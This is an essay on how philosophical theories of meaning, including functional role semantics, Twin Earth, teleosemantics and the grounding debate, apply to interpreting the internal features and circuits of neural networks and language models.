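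We could assign the content to the whole group of components that fill the role. This suits the case where the output needs only one of A and B, since removing the whole group destroys the behaviour. But a group made up of A, B and an unused copy would pass the same test. Wang and colleagues' *minimality* requirement excludes the copy, because it requires every member of a circuit to make a difference once some set of other members is removed. A and B each make a difference when the other is removed, but the copy never does.

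But when either A or B alone can make the later layers treat a picture as one of a horse, it seems wrong to say that only the group represents a horse. If A is active on a picture of a horse in fog and B isn't, we want to say that they represent the picture in conflicting ways, which we can't say if neither has content of its own. If instead A responds to manes and B to hooves, and the score for "horse" rises only when both are active, then A represents manes, B represents hooves, and only the two together represent a horse. So whether content belongs to parts or groups depends on how the later layers combine the parts, which Chen's pair of experiments helps to determine.

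Neither answer is quite right when components' outputs are added together, as they normally are in language models. Each head adds its output to a shared vector, and later components read the total. If three heads all write "Mary" along the same direction, later components receive only the sum, so how much each head contributed makes no difference to them. The best candidate for the vehicle is then the shared vector's value along that direction, which the heads produce. If a backup takes over from a name mover, a different head produces the same representation. On this view, much of what looks like redundant representation is redundant production of one representation. The view would not apply to heads that wrote "Mary" along different directions, because later components could then read their contributions separately and use them differently.

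The same distinction affects how researchers label features. A feature whose removal changes nothing may be half of a pair, a backup or an unused copy, so researchers can't justify a label such as "irrelevant" until they have also removed the likely alternatives. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and modern models have far more components. Conditional co-ablation needs only 284 evaluations to rank the 141 candidates, but researchers must already have found the name movers, and the method finds only the backups for those heads.

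Removing enough components together will eventually ruin any behaviour, so joint tests need to compare the result with that of removing other, equally damaging sets, as Gong and colleagues did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits found also vary with how researchers divide up the network, select connections and measure success. Even the full circuit that Wang's group found, which had 26 heads and included the backups, was incomplete, because something outside it also contributed to the behaviour. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, the largest difference they found was 87% of the model's original score.

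Patrawala and colleagues draw a further consequence for dictionaries of features. They suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, so a researcher who labels the first layer's output may be labelling features that the next layer will remove. If the first layer writes *horse* and the next cancels it, the model's later behaviour will have little to do with horses, and a label based on the first layer alone will seem to have many false alarms. Examining what remains after the second layer would better show what the rest of the network uses.

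Conversely, one label may not be enough for a component with several roles. Superposition is one reason to expect such components. Wang and colleagues found heads that usually continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". In the sentences about Mary and John, the same heads instead supplied information about where the repeated name had first occurred.

Sometimes a component seems to have several roles only because we have described its one role too narrowly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares a task about names in GPT-2 medium with one about the colours of objects, and finds that part of the circuit for names more generally copies an item from a list of options. The label "copies the remaining name" would fit an attention head in this part of the circuit on the first task but not on the second, while "copies the option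 that the context leaves open" would fit both. We could test the broader label by using lists of other things, such as cities or numbers, and checking whether the same heads still do the copying.

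## Can roles inside a network reach things outside it?

An attention head that copies "Mary" from one part of a text to another does the same thing whether Mary is the writer's sister, a queen or a character in a novel. We can fully describe what it does without mentioning anyone called Mary. A role that stops at the edge of the system in this way is called *short-armed*. For people, Block puts the edge at the skin, so their short-armed roles run from the sense organs to the muscles. An image classifier's short-armed roles run from pixel brightness to label scores.

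A *long-armed* role also includes causes and effects outside the network. For the horse pattern, the causes might include a horse in a field and the camera that photographed it, and an effect might be that a vet later finds the picture in a folder called "horses".

### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Suppose a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet", and neither knows any chemistry. Everything in their heads is the same, but Putnam argued that the woman is talking about H₂O and her double about XYZ. If he is right, short-armed roles, which include only what happens inside the head, don't settle what a word refers to.

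The two women can't be quite identical, because people's heads contain a lot of water. A version in Block's 1986 paper avoids this problem. A teenager on Earth and her double each say "Michael Jackson struts", and each means her own planet's singer. Earth's singer struts, but the other singer can't, so a stuntman does it for him. The Earth teenager's sentence is therefore true and her double's is false, although nothing in their heads differs.

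Exact doubles are easy to make with networks. Suppose Twin Earth's "horses" look just like ours but belong to an unrelated species. Each planet trains a classifier, from the same starting weights, on photographs that match pixel for pixel. The two networks end up with identical weights, so they share every short-armed role. By Putnam's reasoning, the same pattern represents horses in our network and the other species in theirs.

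This difference may not matter if we only want to explain what a network can do. In the chapter after *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins argues that computational theories try to explain abilities that a system could keep in very different surroundings. Doubles share all of these abilities, so the two classifiers would score equally well on any set of pictures. But researchers who report that a network represents horses are making a claim about horses, and the shared abilities support that claim no better than one about the other species.

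### Two factors

Two-factor theories respond by dividing meaning into an internal part and an external part. Block, Hartry Field and Colin McGinn all defended versions of this. The internal factor is the short-armed role. The external factor is what an expression refers to, or what would make it true, and explaining that is left to another theory, such as a causal one. Each factor distinguishes cases that the other can't, as these examples from Block show:

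| Pair of sentences | Internal role | External factor |
|---|---|---|
| "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" | different | same |
| "Water is more greenish than bluish", on Earth and on Twin Earth | same | different |
| "I am ill", said by you and by me | same | different |

The last pair suggests how the two factors could work together. Two speakers use "I" by the same rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking, so it refers to a different person in each case. Block thinks internal meaning in general determines a function from contexts to referents. For "water", the function would give H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

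Harman kept a single factor, the long-armed role, and didn't assume that it had a separable internal part. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what, if the factors are separate, would stop a sentence from having the internal role of "Water is greenish" but being true if and only if three is a prime number. Block replies that role theory doesn't restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question. His reply is fair, but it is awkward for researchers who hope to infer content from a role. If any role could go with any truth condition, we could measure the horse pattern's role perfectly and learn nothing about what it refers to. Reading terms by best fit adds some restriction, since it requires the outside states to be related in roughly the way the tokens are.

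Cummins doubts that extending functional roles into the environment, or giving them "long arms", would determine a single content. He argues that including the environment makes a system harder to interpret, but that the system will still have many interpretations if it has any. The idea also seems to require one set of laws covering both the organism and its surroundings. Mechanics and thermodynamics cover both, but neither has a term for cats or shirts.

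His first point seems too pessimistic. If the long arm ends at actual horses, we don't have to interpret the horses, just as Lewis thought an actual causal connection needed no interpreting. The second point is harder to answer, because the chain from a horse to the pixels also includes light, a lens and a photograph, and the physics of the chain doesn't give us the reason we need to stop at the horse.

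### Could the inside be enough?

Rapaport argues that internal relations among symbols are enough for understanding a language. His example is Cassie, a program whose mind is a network of linked nodes. The word "round" is linked to a node for roundness, which is linked to other nodes, such as one for having a curved surface. If we showed Cassie a ball through a camera, the program would gain another node but still have no contact with the ball itself.

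Rapaport argues that reference to outside things plays no part in explaining how a thinker understands, because a thinker has access only to its own representations of things, and what it can't access can't help to explain its understanding. Even truth is internal on this view. When Oscar, another thinker, calls Cassie's statement true, he is only saying that he believes it too.

Understanding then comes in degrees, depending on how many links there are. A patient can carry a message from a doctor to a dentist without understanding it, because the patient can't link its terms to anything else. Rapaport also quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's claim that if someone renamed all the terms in a very large knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, we could still reconstruct what each must be.

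Block reports that Fodor objected to a related view by comparing it to giving someone directions to a library book that contains the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo", and then claiming that the directions are what the sentence means. Following them would lead only to more words, not to Napoleon. The weak point in Rapaport's argument is the premise that what a thinker can't access can't matter. A person's memory of their first teacher is a memory of that teacher because the two met, even if the person can't now inspect the connection. The renamed database doesn't support the argument either, because *we* would reconstruct the names, using our knowledge of the world.

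Rapaport accepts that an outside observer can assign reference and truth conditions, but he denies that these explain how Cassie understands. Interpretability researchers are outside observers, so even if he is right, they still have to find out what the horse pattern refers to.

### If every link counts

If role theorists can't separate the links that fix a word's meaning from those that only reflect beliefs, every link helps fix the meaning. The holism objection is that no two people would then share a content, since no two people have all the same links. Fodor and Lepore added that nobody could translate anything, change their mind, or contradict an earlier statement, because the words would have changed their meaning in the meantime.

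Rapaport accepts some of these results and denies that they are bad. He cites Bertrand Russell's remark that if we all meant exactly the same things by our words, we would have no need to communicate. If you and I disagree about what "punt" means, we can talk about it and adjust. Rapaport also thinks the links around a concept include a stable core, rather like a dictionary definition, which lets two people share a belief even though their other beliefs differ.

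Another reply is that only certain links fix content. Block mentions two ways of choosing them. Christopher Peacocke picked inferences that thinkers find compelling without a further reason, such as the step from "p and q" to "p". Paul Horwich picked the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Critics answer that this revives an idea W. V. Quine had attacked, that some sentences, such as "bachelors are male", are true by meaning alone. Block replies that links can fix internal content without making any sentence true, because only external content has truth values.

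Fodor and Lepore give another reason to leave some links out. Someone may think rattling snakes are dangerous without thinking that snakes or rattling things in general are, so the full role of "rattling snake" isn't simply built from the roles of its parts. If the meaning of a phrase is built from the meanings of its parts, the inference to danger can't belong to the meaning of "rattling snake". A network that adds a *red* vector to a *circle* vector raises the same issue. It may have learned that red circles often appear on road signs, and we wouldn't want that to change what *red* or *circle* means.

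Taken strictly, holism would make it false that two separately trained models both have a horse feature. But researchers can't compare the features directly anyway. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that if we train the same program twice from random starting values, its vectors for "cat" will point in different directions. What stays the same is how the vectors are related to one another. Suppose two networks have these vectors, all of length 1:

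| | Horse | Zebra | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Network B | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The vectors in B are those in A rotated by a quarter turn, so no vector in A equals its counterpart in B. But if we measure the similarity of two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, both networks give 0.8 for horse and zebra, −0.6 for horse and lorry, and 0 for zebra and lorry. Comparing networks by their tables of similarities is called *representational similarity analysis*.

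Showing both networks the same pictures partly avoids the circularity in judging roles by their similarity, because researchers can match items without first deciding which features share a content. But this method compares only how the networks arrange their activations. For example, networks that add numbers by adding angles and networks that add them by averaging points both place the numbers on circles, but their later steps differ. We also need to compare the links that explain most of what each feature does. We can reasonably ignore weak links, such as a faint effect on the score for "handbag".

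Even a large difference in role doesn't rule out shared reference. Fodor asked how he and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could mean the same thing by "Water tastes great", when none of her thoughts had the same relation to sights and sounds as his. A two-factor theorist can answer that both had concepts of the same stuff. Likewise, a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text could both represent horses, even if their horse features had little in common, as long as something connected each model to horses. It isn't obvious what that connection could be for the model trained on text.

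### Learning from form alone

Language models learn by predicting missing text. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) observes that most of them are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training data, so they need a general method of guessing. Søgaard takes this to show that they have *inferential semantics*, a grasp of how pieces of text are related, for instance that buying a car is buying a vehicle. Whether they also have *referential semantics*, which relates words to things, is more controversial.

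In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model can't get meaning from text alone. Williams (2025) retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders with the sort of reply the other would have sent. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus can reply sensibly, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one.

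We can set out the argument in three steps:

1. A model trained only on text encounters only form, meaning signals and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning connects these signals with something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn such a connection from the signals alone.

The third step is the weakest. Williams notes that the thought experiment is most persuasive if we assume that a state can be about something in the world only through a causal or informational link. Even then, the octopus isn't completely cut off from coconuts, since they sometimes cause islanders to send the signal for "coconut". Williams considers this kind of indirect link but sees a serious obstacle to it. People often talk about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

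### Matching the structure of the world

Another way to reject the third step is to appeal to structure. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Williams describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three text-trained language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of the similarities people see between colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, with words for similar colours tending to produce similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly found that events were arranged in the order they happened along certain directions in a model's activations.

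A match like this isn't enough, since Newman's objection shows how easily a structure can match something. Most defenders therefore also require the system to *exploit* the match, meaning that it succeeds at a task because the match holds. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly. According to several models of route planning, the brain can run this network while the rat is standing still to find the shortest way to a goal. A closer match between the connections and the layout of the place produces a better route.

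Language models don't obviously meet this requirement. Suppose a model's activations match colours only because people use "teal" and "turquoise" in similar sentences. Its success at predicting text might then depend only on how well it matches patterns of word use, and its match with the colours would be a side effect. We need a task where the model's success depends on what the world is like, but a text model's task seems to be only to produce the right words. Williams argues that such models might still represent the world, and that this is an empirical question. One promising kind of case is a model that gives someone directions across a city, because whether the person arrives depends on the streets, even though the model outputs only words.

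### Dictionaries that nobody supervised

Søgaard's evidence for referential semantics comes from translation. Suppose we train one set of word vectors on English text and another on German text, without any translations. If people use the two vocabularies in similar ways, the two sets will have similar shapes. A program can then search for the rotation that best aligns them and find the nearest English word to each German one. When this works, the nearest English word to "Hund" is "dog".

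Let p be the claim that language models learn only syntax or inferential semantics, and q the claim that researchers can recover dictionaries in this way. Søgaard argues:

if p, then not q; but q; therefore not p.

The second premise, q, is an experimental result, but there is a problem with the first. Suppose we took a library of novels about dragons and replaced each word with an invented one, using the same replacement wherever that word appeared. Vectors trained on the original and disguised novels would line up almost perfectly, but this would show only that corresponding words have the same pattern of use. A defender of p could therefore accept the dictionaries and say that English and German speakers reason about dogs in similar ways.

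Søgaard anticipates some of this by distinguishing *weak* reference, to some representation of the world, from *strong* reference, to the world itself. He claims experimental support only for the weak kind. He also cites matches between language models and image models, which are better evidence than matches between two languages because photographs of dogs connect to dogs much more directly than words do. But researchers build the map between the models, and the language model doesn't use it.

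### Feedback and causal history

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked in 2023 what could make a network's vectors be about things, and not just related to other vectors. They called this the *vector grounding problem*. They argue that a state needs the right causal and historical relations to the world, and that some language models have these, particularly models trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who rates an answer about Paris can mark it down because it is false, even if it is likely to appear in a text, so the facts about Paris help to shape the model.

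Søgaard objects that two identical models could then differ in whether they refer to anything. Suppose only one gets the further training, and its answers are already so good that the training changes nothing. On this view, that model would refer to things and its copy wouldn't. Someone who accepts Putnam's argument already believes that identical systems can differ in reference, but this case is stranger than Twin Earth because the extra history had no effect. A more serious weakness is that raters often can't check an answer. When they reward whatever sounds right, the training connects the model with what sounds right to them.

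Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look for content outside the system. In their main example, a bank's neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank rejects her mortgage application. She asks what makes the number a measure of her creditworthiness. She can't find out by inspecting the network, since it has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. The network learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. If the bank had trained the same program on different examples, it could have predicted political affiliation or favourite films instead.

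Cappelen and Dever think externalist theories, which explain content partly by a system's relations to its surroundings, are the right kind for AI systems. But the existing theories describe how humans make these connections, so they think we have to abstract from the human details before applying the theories to AI. For example, Saul Kripke held that a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, through a chain of speakers who passed it on. Cappelen and Dever adapt this idea to explain how SmartCredit's causal history lets it express that someone is high risk.

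Training history gives a plausible answer about the final score but is less helpful about the network's parts. Lucie also points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. That unit has the same training history as all the others, so we need its role to distinguish its content from theirs. The history is also ambiguous, because it connects the score to people's creditworthiness only through the assessors' opinions of it. If the assessors were prejudiced against certain neighbourhoods, the network was trained to match that prejudice too.

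Søgaard combines the two approaches. He suggests that internal structure is the more natural way to fix what colour concepts refer to, while names depend more on chains of communication. This seems sensible, because colours are related to one another in a rich pattern that a model could reproduce, whereas the way "James" is used does little to distinguish one James from another.

### Models that agree with one another

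Ramidi and Scharp survey evidence that separately trained models match one another's structure, even when they learn from different kinds of data. We wouldn't expect this if language models matched the world's structure only by accident. In a 2025 study, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match an image model's categories with a language model's words without giving their program any correct pairs. The program compared the similarities among the pictures with the similarities among the words and searched for the pairing that made them agree best. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all, and the best one was sometimes completely correct. A version designed for larger problems classified pictures in a standard set of ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

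Du and colleagues looked for similar agreement between people and two AI models in 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. The 1,854 objects had a similar arrangement for people and for both models. Other results are much weaker. When He and colleagues compared two kinds of word vectors with recordings of brain activity, the average correlations were about 0.06 and 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match.

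A perfect match still wouldn't show that two models refer to the same things. In the network that represents the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, turning the circle by one month, so that January takes February's place and so on, keeps every distance the same. So does reversing the order of the months. In total, 24 pairings preserve every distance, and only one pairs every month with itself. Most real domains are less regular, which is why blind matching can work. But irregularity doesn't help with Twin Earth, where the two classifiers have identical weights and, on Putnam's view, represent different animals.

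The agreement also has more than one possible explanation. Huh's group took it as a sign that networks were converging on reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject this and suggest that the shared structure might come from the training methods, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions peculiar to life on Earth. People made all the text and nearly all the pictures that these models learn from, and they chose what to write about and what to photograph. If two text models both place whales close to fish, it may be because their training data came from people who thought of whales as fish.

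## How can a role-based reading say that a network is wrong?

If two text models place whales close to fish, we could say that they are wrong about whales, or that they are right about how the people who wrote their training data thought of whales. The same choice comes up for single states. Suppose our classifier's horse pattern appears for horses and also for some cows photographed at night. Either the pattern represents *horse* and the network has mistaken those cows for horses, or it represents *horse or cow at night* and the network has made no mistake.

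This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. It affects every error, because we can always add whatever caused a state by mistake to the list of things that the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that a simple causal theory counts every apparent error as correct. That is a serious fault if, as many philosophers think, a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

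Defining content by functional role doesn't avoid the problem of explaining error. A state's role includes what typically produces it, so if cows at night regularly produce the horse pattern, they belong to its role along with horses. A similar problem arises in the encyclopedia's discussion of organs. We say that a damaged pineal gland is malfunctioning because it still has the function of secreting melatonin. If its function were only what it is disposed to do, a gland that couldn't secrete melatonin wouldn't have that function, so it couldn't fail to perform it.

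### Mistakes that look like extra meanings

Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, explain why misrepresentation matters for interpretability. They imagine a network that cleans up noisy images. Given a picture of a cow at night, it might represent the cow as a horse and fill in the details of a horse. A researcher who looks for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse won't find one, because the network's horse vector is also active for this cow. The vector will seem to have several meanings, when it has only one and the network is sometimes wrong.

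Suppose the horse pattern is active on 1,000 pictures, 960 of horses and 40 of cows at night. The label "horse" is wrong for 40 of them, and "horse or cow at night" is wrong for none. If a program scores labels only by how well they predict the pattern's activity, the longer label will score higher. Labels that cover the network's other mistakes will also score higher, so the program will never report that the network got something wrong.

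The researcher's measurements could also be at fault, as a commenter on the post pointed out. An entry in a sparse dictionary might be a slightly inaccurate copy of the network's own horse direction, so that the entry responds to a cow when the network's direction doesn't. We can check this, because in that case the later layers would not treat the cow as a horse.

When a classifier labels a raccoon "cat", we call the label wrong because we know what the classifier is supposed to do. Wentworth and Petersen want an account of how a system can be wrong by its own standard, without relying on an outside interpreter's.

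### Error as imperfect fit

Suppose an adding machine gives the right sum for 99 of the 100 pairs of digits, but displays "16" when someone enters 7 and then 8. According to *Interpretational Semantics*, a simulation that mostly works misrepresents its target where it fails, while one that fails badly enough doesn't represent the target at all. The difference is a matter of degree. Our machine works well enough to count as adding, so its "16" misrepresents the sum of 7 and 8.

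The disjunction problem arises here too. If an adding machine's only mistake is to give 16 for 7 plus 8, it perfectly matches a rival function that is the same as addition except for that sum. Cummins thinks this rival does no more harm than other extra interpretations, since we still need addition to explain why a shopkeeper's totals are nearly always right. He wonders whether covariation theorists could similarly prefer an imperfect correlation with an important property to a perfect correlation with an unimportant one. He has some sympathy with the idea, but suspects that they were hoping to avoid such choices.

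His own account still leaves the choice of target to us, so it can't settle whether the horse pattern is wrong about cows. Geiger and colleagues find the same difficulty in causal abstraction. When an algorithm describes a network almost perfectly, another algorithm with the exceptions written into it describes the network perfectly, and strictly speaking the network implements that second one. We therefore need a reason to prefer the first algorithm if we want to blame the exceptions on states that misrepresent. They suggest two possible reasons. The first algorithm may be simpler, and so more useful for prediction, or the larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them.

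Choosing the shortest description works well for isolated mistakes. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one picture from 1,000. Suppose it takes 30 bits to add "or cow at night" to the label "horse". If the pattern appeared for only one cow, the shortest description would be "horse, with one exception", and the exception would count as an error. If it appeared for 40 cows, listing them would take about 400 bits, so the longer label would give a shorter description overall and the cows would no longer count as errors. Regular mistakes are the ones we most need to find, but the more regularly a network makes a mistake, the less useful this method is for identifying it.

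Whether the network corrects itself is a better guide in such cases. If later layers detect horns and cancel the horse pattern, we can count the pattern as an error about cows, however often cows activate it. But we can't use this test on mistakes that the network never corrects.

Cummins also warns that when a simulation fails, often no particular part is at fault. If a bridge program plays badly, a programmer might be able to fix it by changing either how it stores the cards or how it uses them. When the classifier labels a cow "horse", the horse pattern may be wrong, or it may correctly represent *large four-legged animal* and the later layers may rely on it too heavily. A researcher who relies on best fit should therefore collect the cases where the algorithm fails and check whether the network corrects any of them. As in Harding's test for misrepresentation, they could then alter one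 state at a time to see which change repairs the output.

### Predictions that fail

Another commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post proposes that a state is wrong when it leads to bad predictions. If we take a cow for a horse in the dark, we expect to see a horse when we point a torch at it, but we see a cow.

Two hypothetical networks predict what a camera in a valley will show when someone switches on a torch. In this valley, 95% of the horses have brown fur but only 5% of the cows do. Each network has a state that appears equally often for horses and cows in the dark. This state leads the first network to predict brown fur with 95% confidence and the second to predict it with 50% confidence.

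The first figure is right for horses. The second is right for a group that is half horses and half cows, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. So the first network's state is best read as *horse*, and it is wrong about the cows. The second network's state is best read as *horse or cow in the dark*, and it isn't wrong about any of these animals. The same scenes produce both states, so a covariation theorist could not distinguish them.

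We can measure how badly the predictions turn out by their *surprise*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to what happened:

| Confidence in brown fur | Surprise if the fur is brown | Surprise if it isn't | Average over all the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits | 2.20 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

One failed prediction doesn't prove that a network has misrepresented an animal. The first network would also predict the wrong colour for a grey horse, even though it correctly represented the animal as a horse. We should look at many predictions together, such as whether the animal has horns and how it will react to a carrot.

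This answer suits functional role semantics because it relies only on the state's role. Cows are among the state's causes, but its effects are appropriate only for horses, and this mismatch is the error. But training tends to remove such mismatches. If the first network had seen plenty of cows in the dark, training would have lowered its confidence towards 50%, the value that minimises average surprise. So we should expect such errors mainly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

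The answer also assumes that we already know what the network's outputs mean. The camera network predicts pixels, so we can compare its predictions with the next picture. A language model predicts words, and an essay by someone who believes the earth is flat will probably include that claim. A model that predicts the claim is predicting the text well, as Wentworth and Petersen note, so a state that leads it to write a falsehood needn't be wrong by this test.

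To apply the test to the horse pattern, a researcher would activate it while the network processes a picture that gives little other evidence about the animal. They would then record the network's predictions about features such as fur and horns, and compare them with how often those features occur among horses alone and among horses and dark cows together.

### What training selected a state to do

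Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it helped our ancestors survive. Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to representations. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau describes monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes because the responses help the monkeys survive when those predators are present. If a monkey gives the eagle call for a harmless stork, the call is false, even though a stork caused it.

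In a network, training could play the part of selection. After each example, the training program changes every weight by

change in weight = −η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

where η is a small positive number. If a slightly stronger connection from *mane* to the horse pattern would have reduced the error, the program strengthens it. Beckmann and Queloz add that, in a language model, a feature has to prove itself through the predictions it leads to.

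Suppose the horse pattern lowers the network's error by an average of 0.2 when it appears for a horse, and raises it by an average of 0.5 when it appears for a cow at night. Over 960 horses and 40 cows, it lowers the error by 192 in total and raises it by 20. The pattern survived training because of its effect on pictures of horses, despite its effect on pictures of cows, so its responses to cows are mistakes. If the network's task had been to recognise farm animals, the pattern's response to cows would have reduced the error too, and *horse or cow at night* would be a better reading. Unlike an appeal to simplicity, this method can count a response as a mistake however regular it is.

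One commenter objects that if the training set contained no cows at night, selection never acted for or against responding to them. A defender can reply that horses still explain why the pattern survived, but *looks like a horse* explains it equally well, since all the horses in the photographs looked like horses. A similar question arises about frogs, which snap at any small, dark, flying thing. Williams gives Nicholas Shea's answer, that the habit persisted because such things were usually flies, or food, and not because they were small and dark. The horse pattern persisted because it helped to match labels, and the labellers had only the pictures to go on. Its history therefore supports the content *what a labeller would call a horse* at least as well as *horse*.

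The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, so the pattern is malfunctioning if later training will discourage its response to cows. Oddly, whether the network is wrong today would then depend on whether anyone trains it again.

Another commenter doubts that training selects anything as small as a horse pattern. A network could recognise every object perfectly even if each component responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as the components combined in the right way. Training acts on parts more directly than natural selection, since it adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error. But this effect depends on all the other weights, so training may select a component for responding to a strange mixture, and we should then label the component as representing that mixture.

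Under teleosemantics, a network's training is part of the evidence for what its patterns represent. Researchers could save copies of the network during training, remove the horse pattern from each copy, and record which examples that copy then gets wrong. Wentworth isn't convinced that teleosemantics is the right approach, but he thinks it at least addresses error, which purely correlational methods don't.

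### Facts or words?

Language models raise a more general form of the worry about labellers. In pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, they are scored only on how well they predict the next piece of text. Suppose Poland moved its capital, but nearly all existing text still gave Warsaw as the answer. Williams explains that "Warsaw" would then be a failure if the model's task were to tell the truth, but a success if its task were to predict likely words. Pretraining can't select against a likely falsehood, because whether a statement is true doesn't affect the score.

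*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Further training changes what they represent, but only to what people believe. On this view, the models' states were never about whales, so the models that place whales close to fish aren't wrong.

One possible reply is that natural selection also depends only on survival and reproduction, yet nobody thinks that a frog's states are all about having offspring. On this view, what a state is about depends on why it helped. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply similar reasoning to pretraining. There are far more ways to state facts than there are facts. For instance, if 200 countries have capitals and English has 50 ways to state a country's capital, a model could memorise 10,000 sentences, or it could learn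 200 facts and 50 forms of words, which is only 250 items. Training should therefore favour states that track the facts. They claim this only for limited domains, and their clearest example is Othello-GPT, where the rules tie the lists of moves closely to the state of the board.

This works less well for facts that people often get wrong. If most writers gave the wrong capital for some country, an internal state that tracked the right one would have increased the error. Where writers are reliable, tracking the facts and tracking what people write would have helped equally. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world *linguistically equivalent* in the extreme case where, roughly, each possible next word has the same probability in both, whatever text comes before it. If nobody has counted the coins in a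 sealed jar, people will write the same things whether the number is odd or even, so training can't select an internal state for tracking which it is.

Training on people's ratings can reward answers for being true. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this allows for error, since a model that occasionally makes things up can still have states whose function is to track the facts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this training, too, only teaches a model to predict tokens. Even if that is right, facts could still have influenced which answers the raters preferred.

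Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises the stronger objection that the model's connection with the world is only derived from its raters. Teleosemantics was convincing for animals that had to find food and avoid predators, because an animal that makes a mistake about a predator may die, whatever anyone believes. But if a rater thinks whales are fish, the model is rewarded for agreeing. Automatic checks, such as running a program the model has written, would make training depend less on what raters believe.

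Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the structure of the world or the structure of word use, which sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. For a purely pretrained model, better performance means giving more probable words, while for a model trained on ratings it can mean giving truer answers.

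Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such an experiment. When they pushed two models' activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. But both models were purely pretrained, so Williams argues that the relevant measure was the probability of their answers, not their truth. The experiment also didn't test any structure based on word use. Even a complete version would need cases where the two structures differ.

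### Function in use

The Swampman objection to basing content on history also applies to networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. They accept that its states would represent nothing, and that there would be no objective basis for calling its answers correct or incorrect. Yet a researcher would predict the same failures for both models. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests counting something as optimised if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it serves a purpose well. This criterion would treat the two models alike.

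Most teleosemanticists base functions on history, according to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI systems are different because they are artefacts. Their *deployment functions* are whatever people design, deploy or use them to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot is supposed to answer them correctly, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting words.

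A component's deployment function is what it does to help the whole system perform its function, whether or not anyone knows about it. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but the proposal still counts forming plates as the minerals' function, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

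Suppose one component helps a chatbot answer questions about animals by carrying information about which ones are fish. If it marks whales as fish, it fails at that job and so misrepresents them. If someone instead uses the same model to imitate a medieval book of beasts, the component may be doing its job when it marks whales as fish. Likewise, a horse pattern that appears for a cow is an error in a camera that opens a gate for horses, but not in one that counts large animals. Judging errors by use seems right for researchers trying to fix a product, since they want to know whether it does what people use it for. They would need to examine how its users judge success and what information each component supplies when the system succeeds.

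The proposal can't be a general theory of content, because it relies on people's intentions, which already have content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, a theory meant to explain how anything comes to be about something can't rely on functions that depend on intentions. This isn't a problem for applying the proposal to AI systems if some other theory explains how people's intentions get their content.

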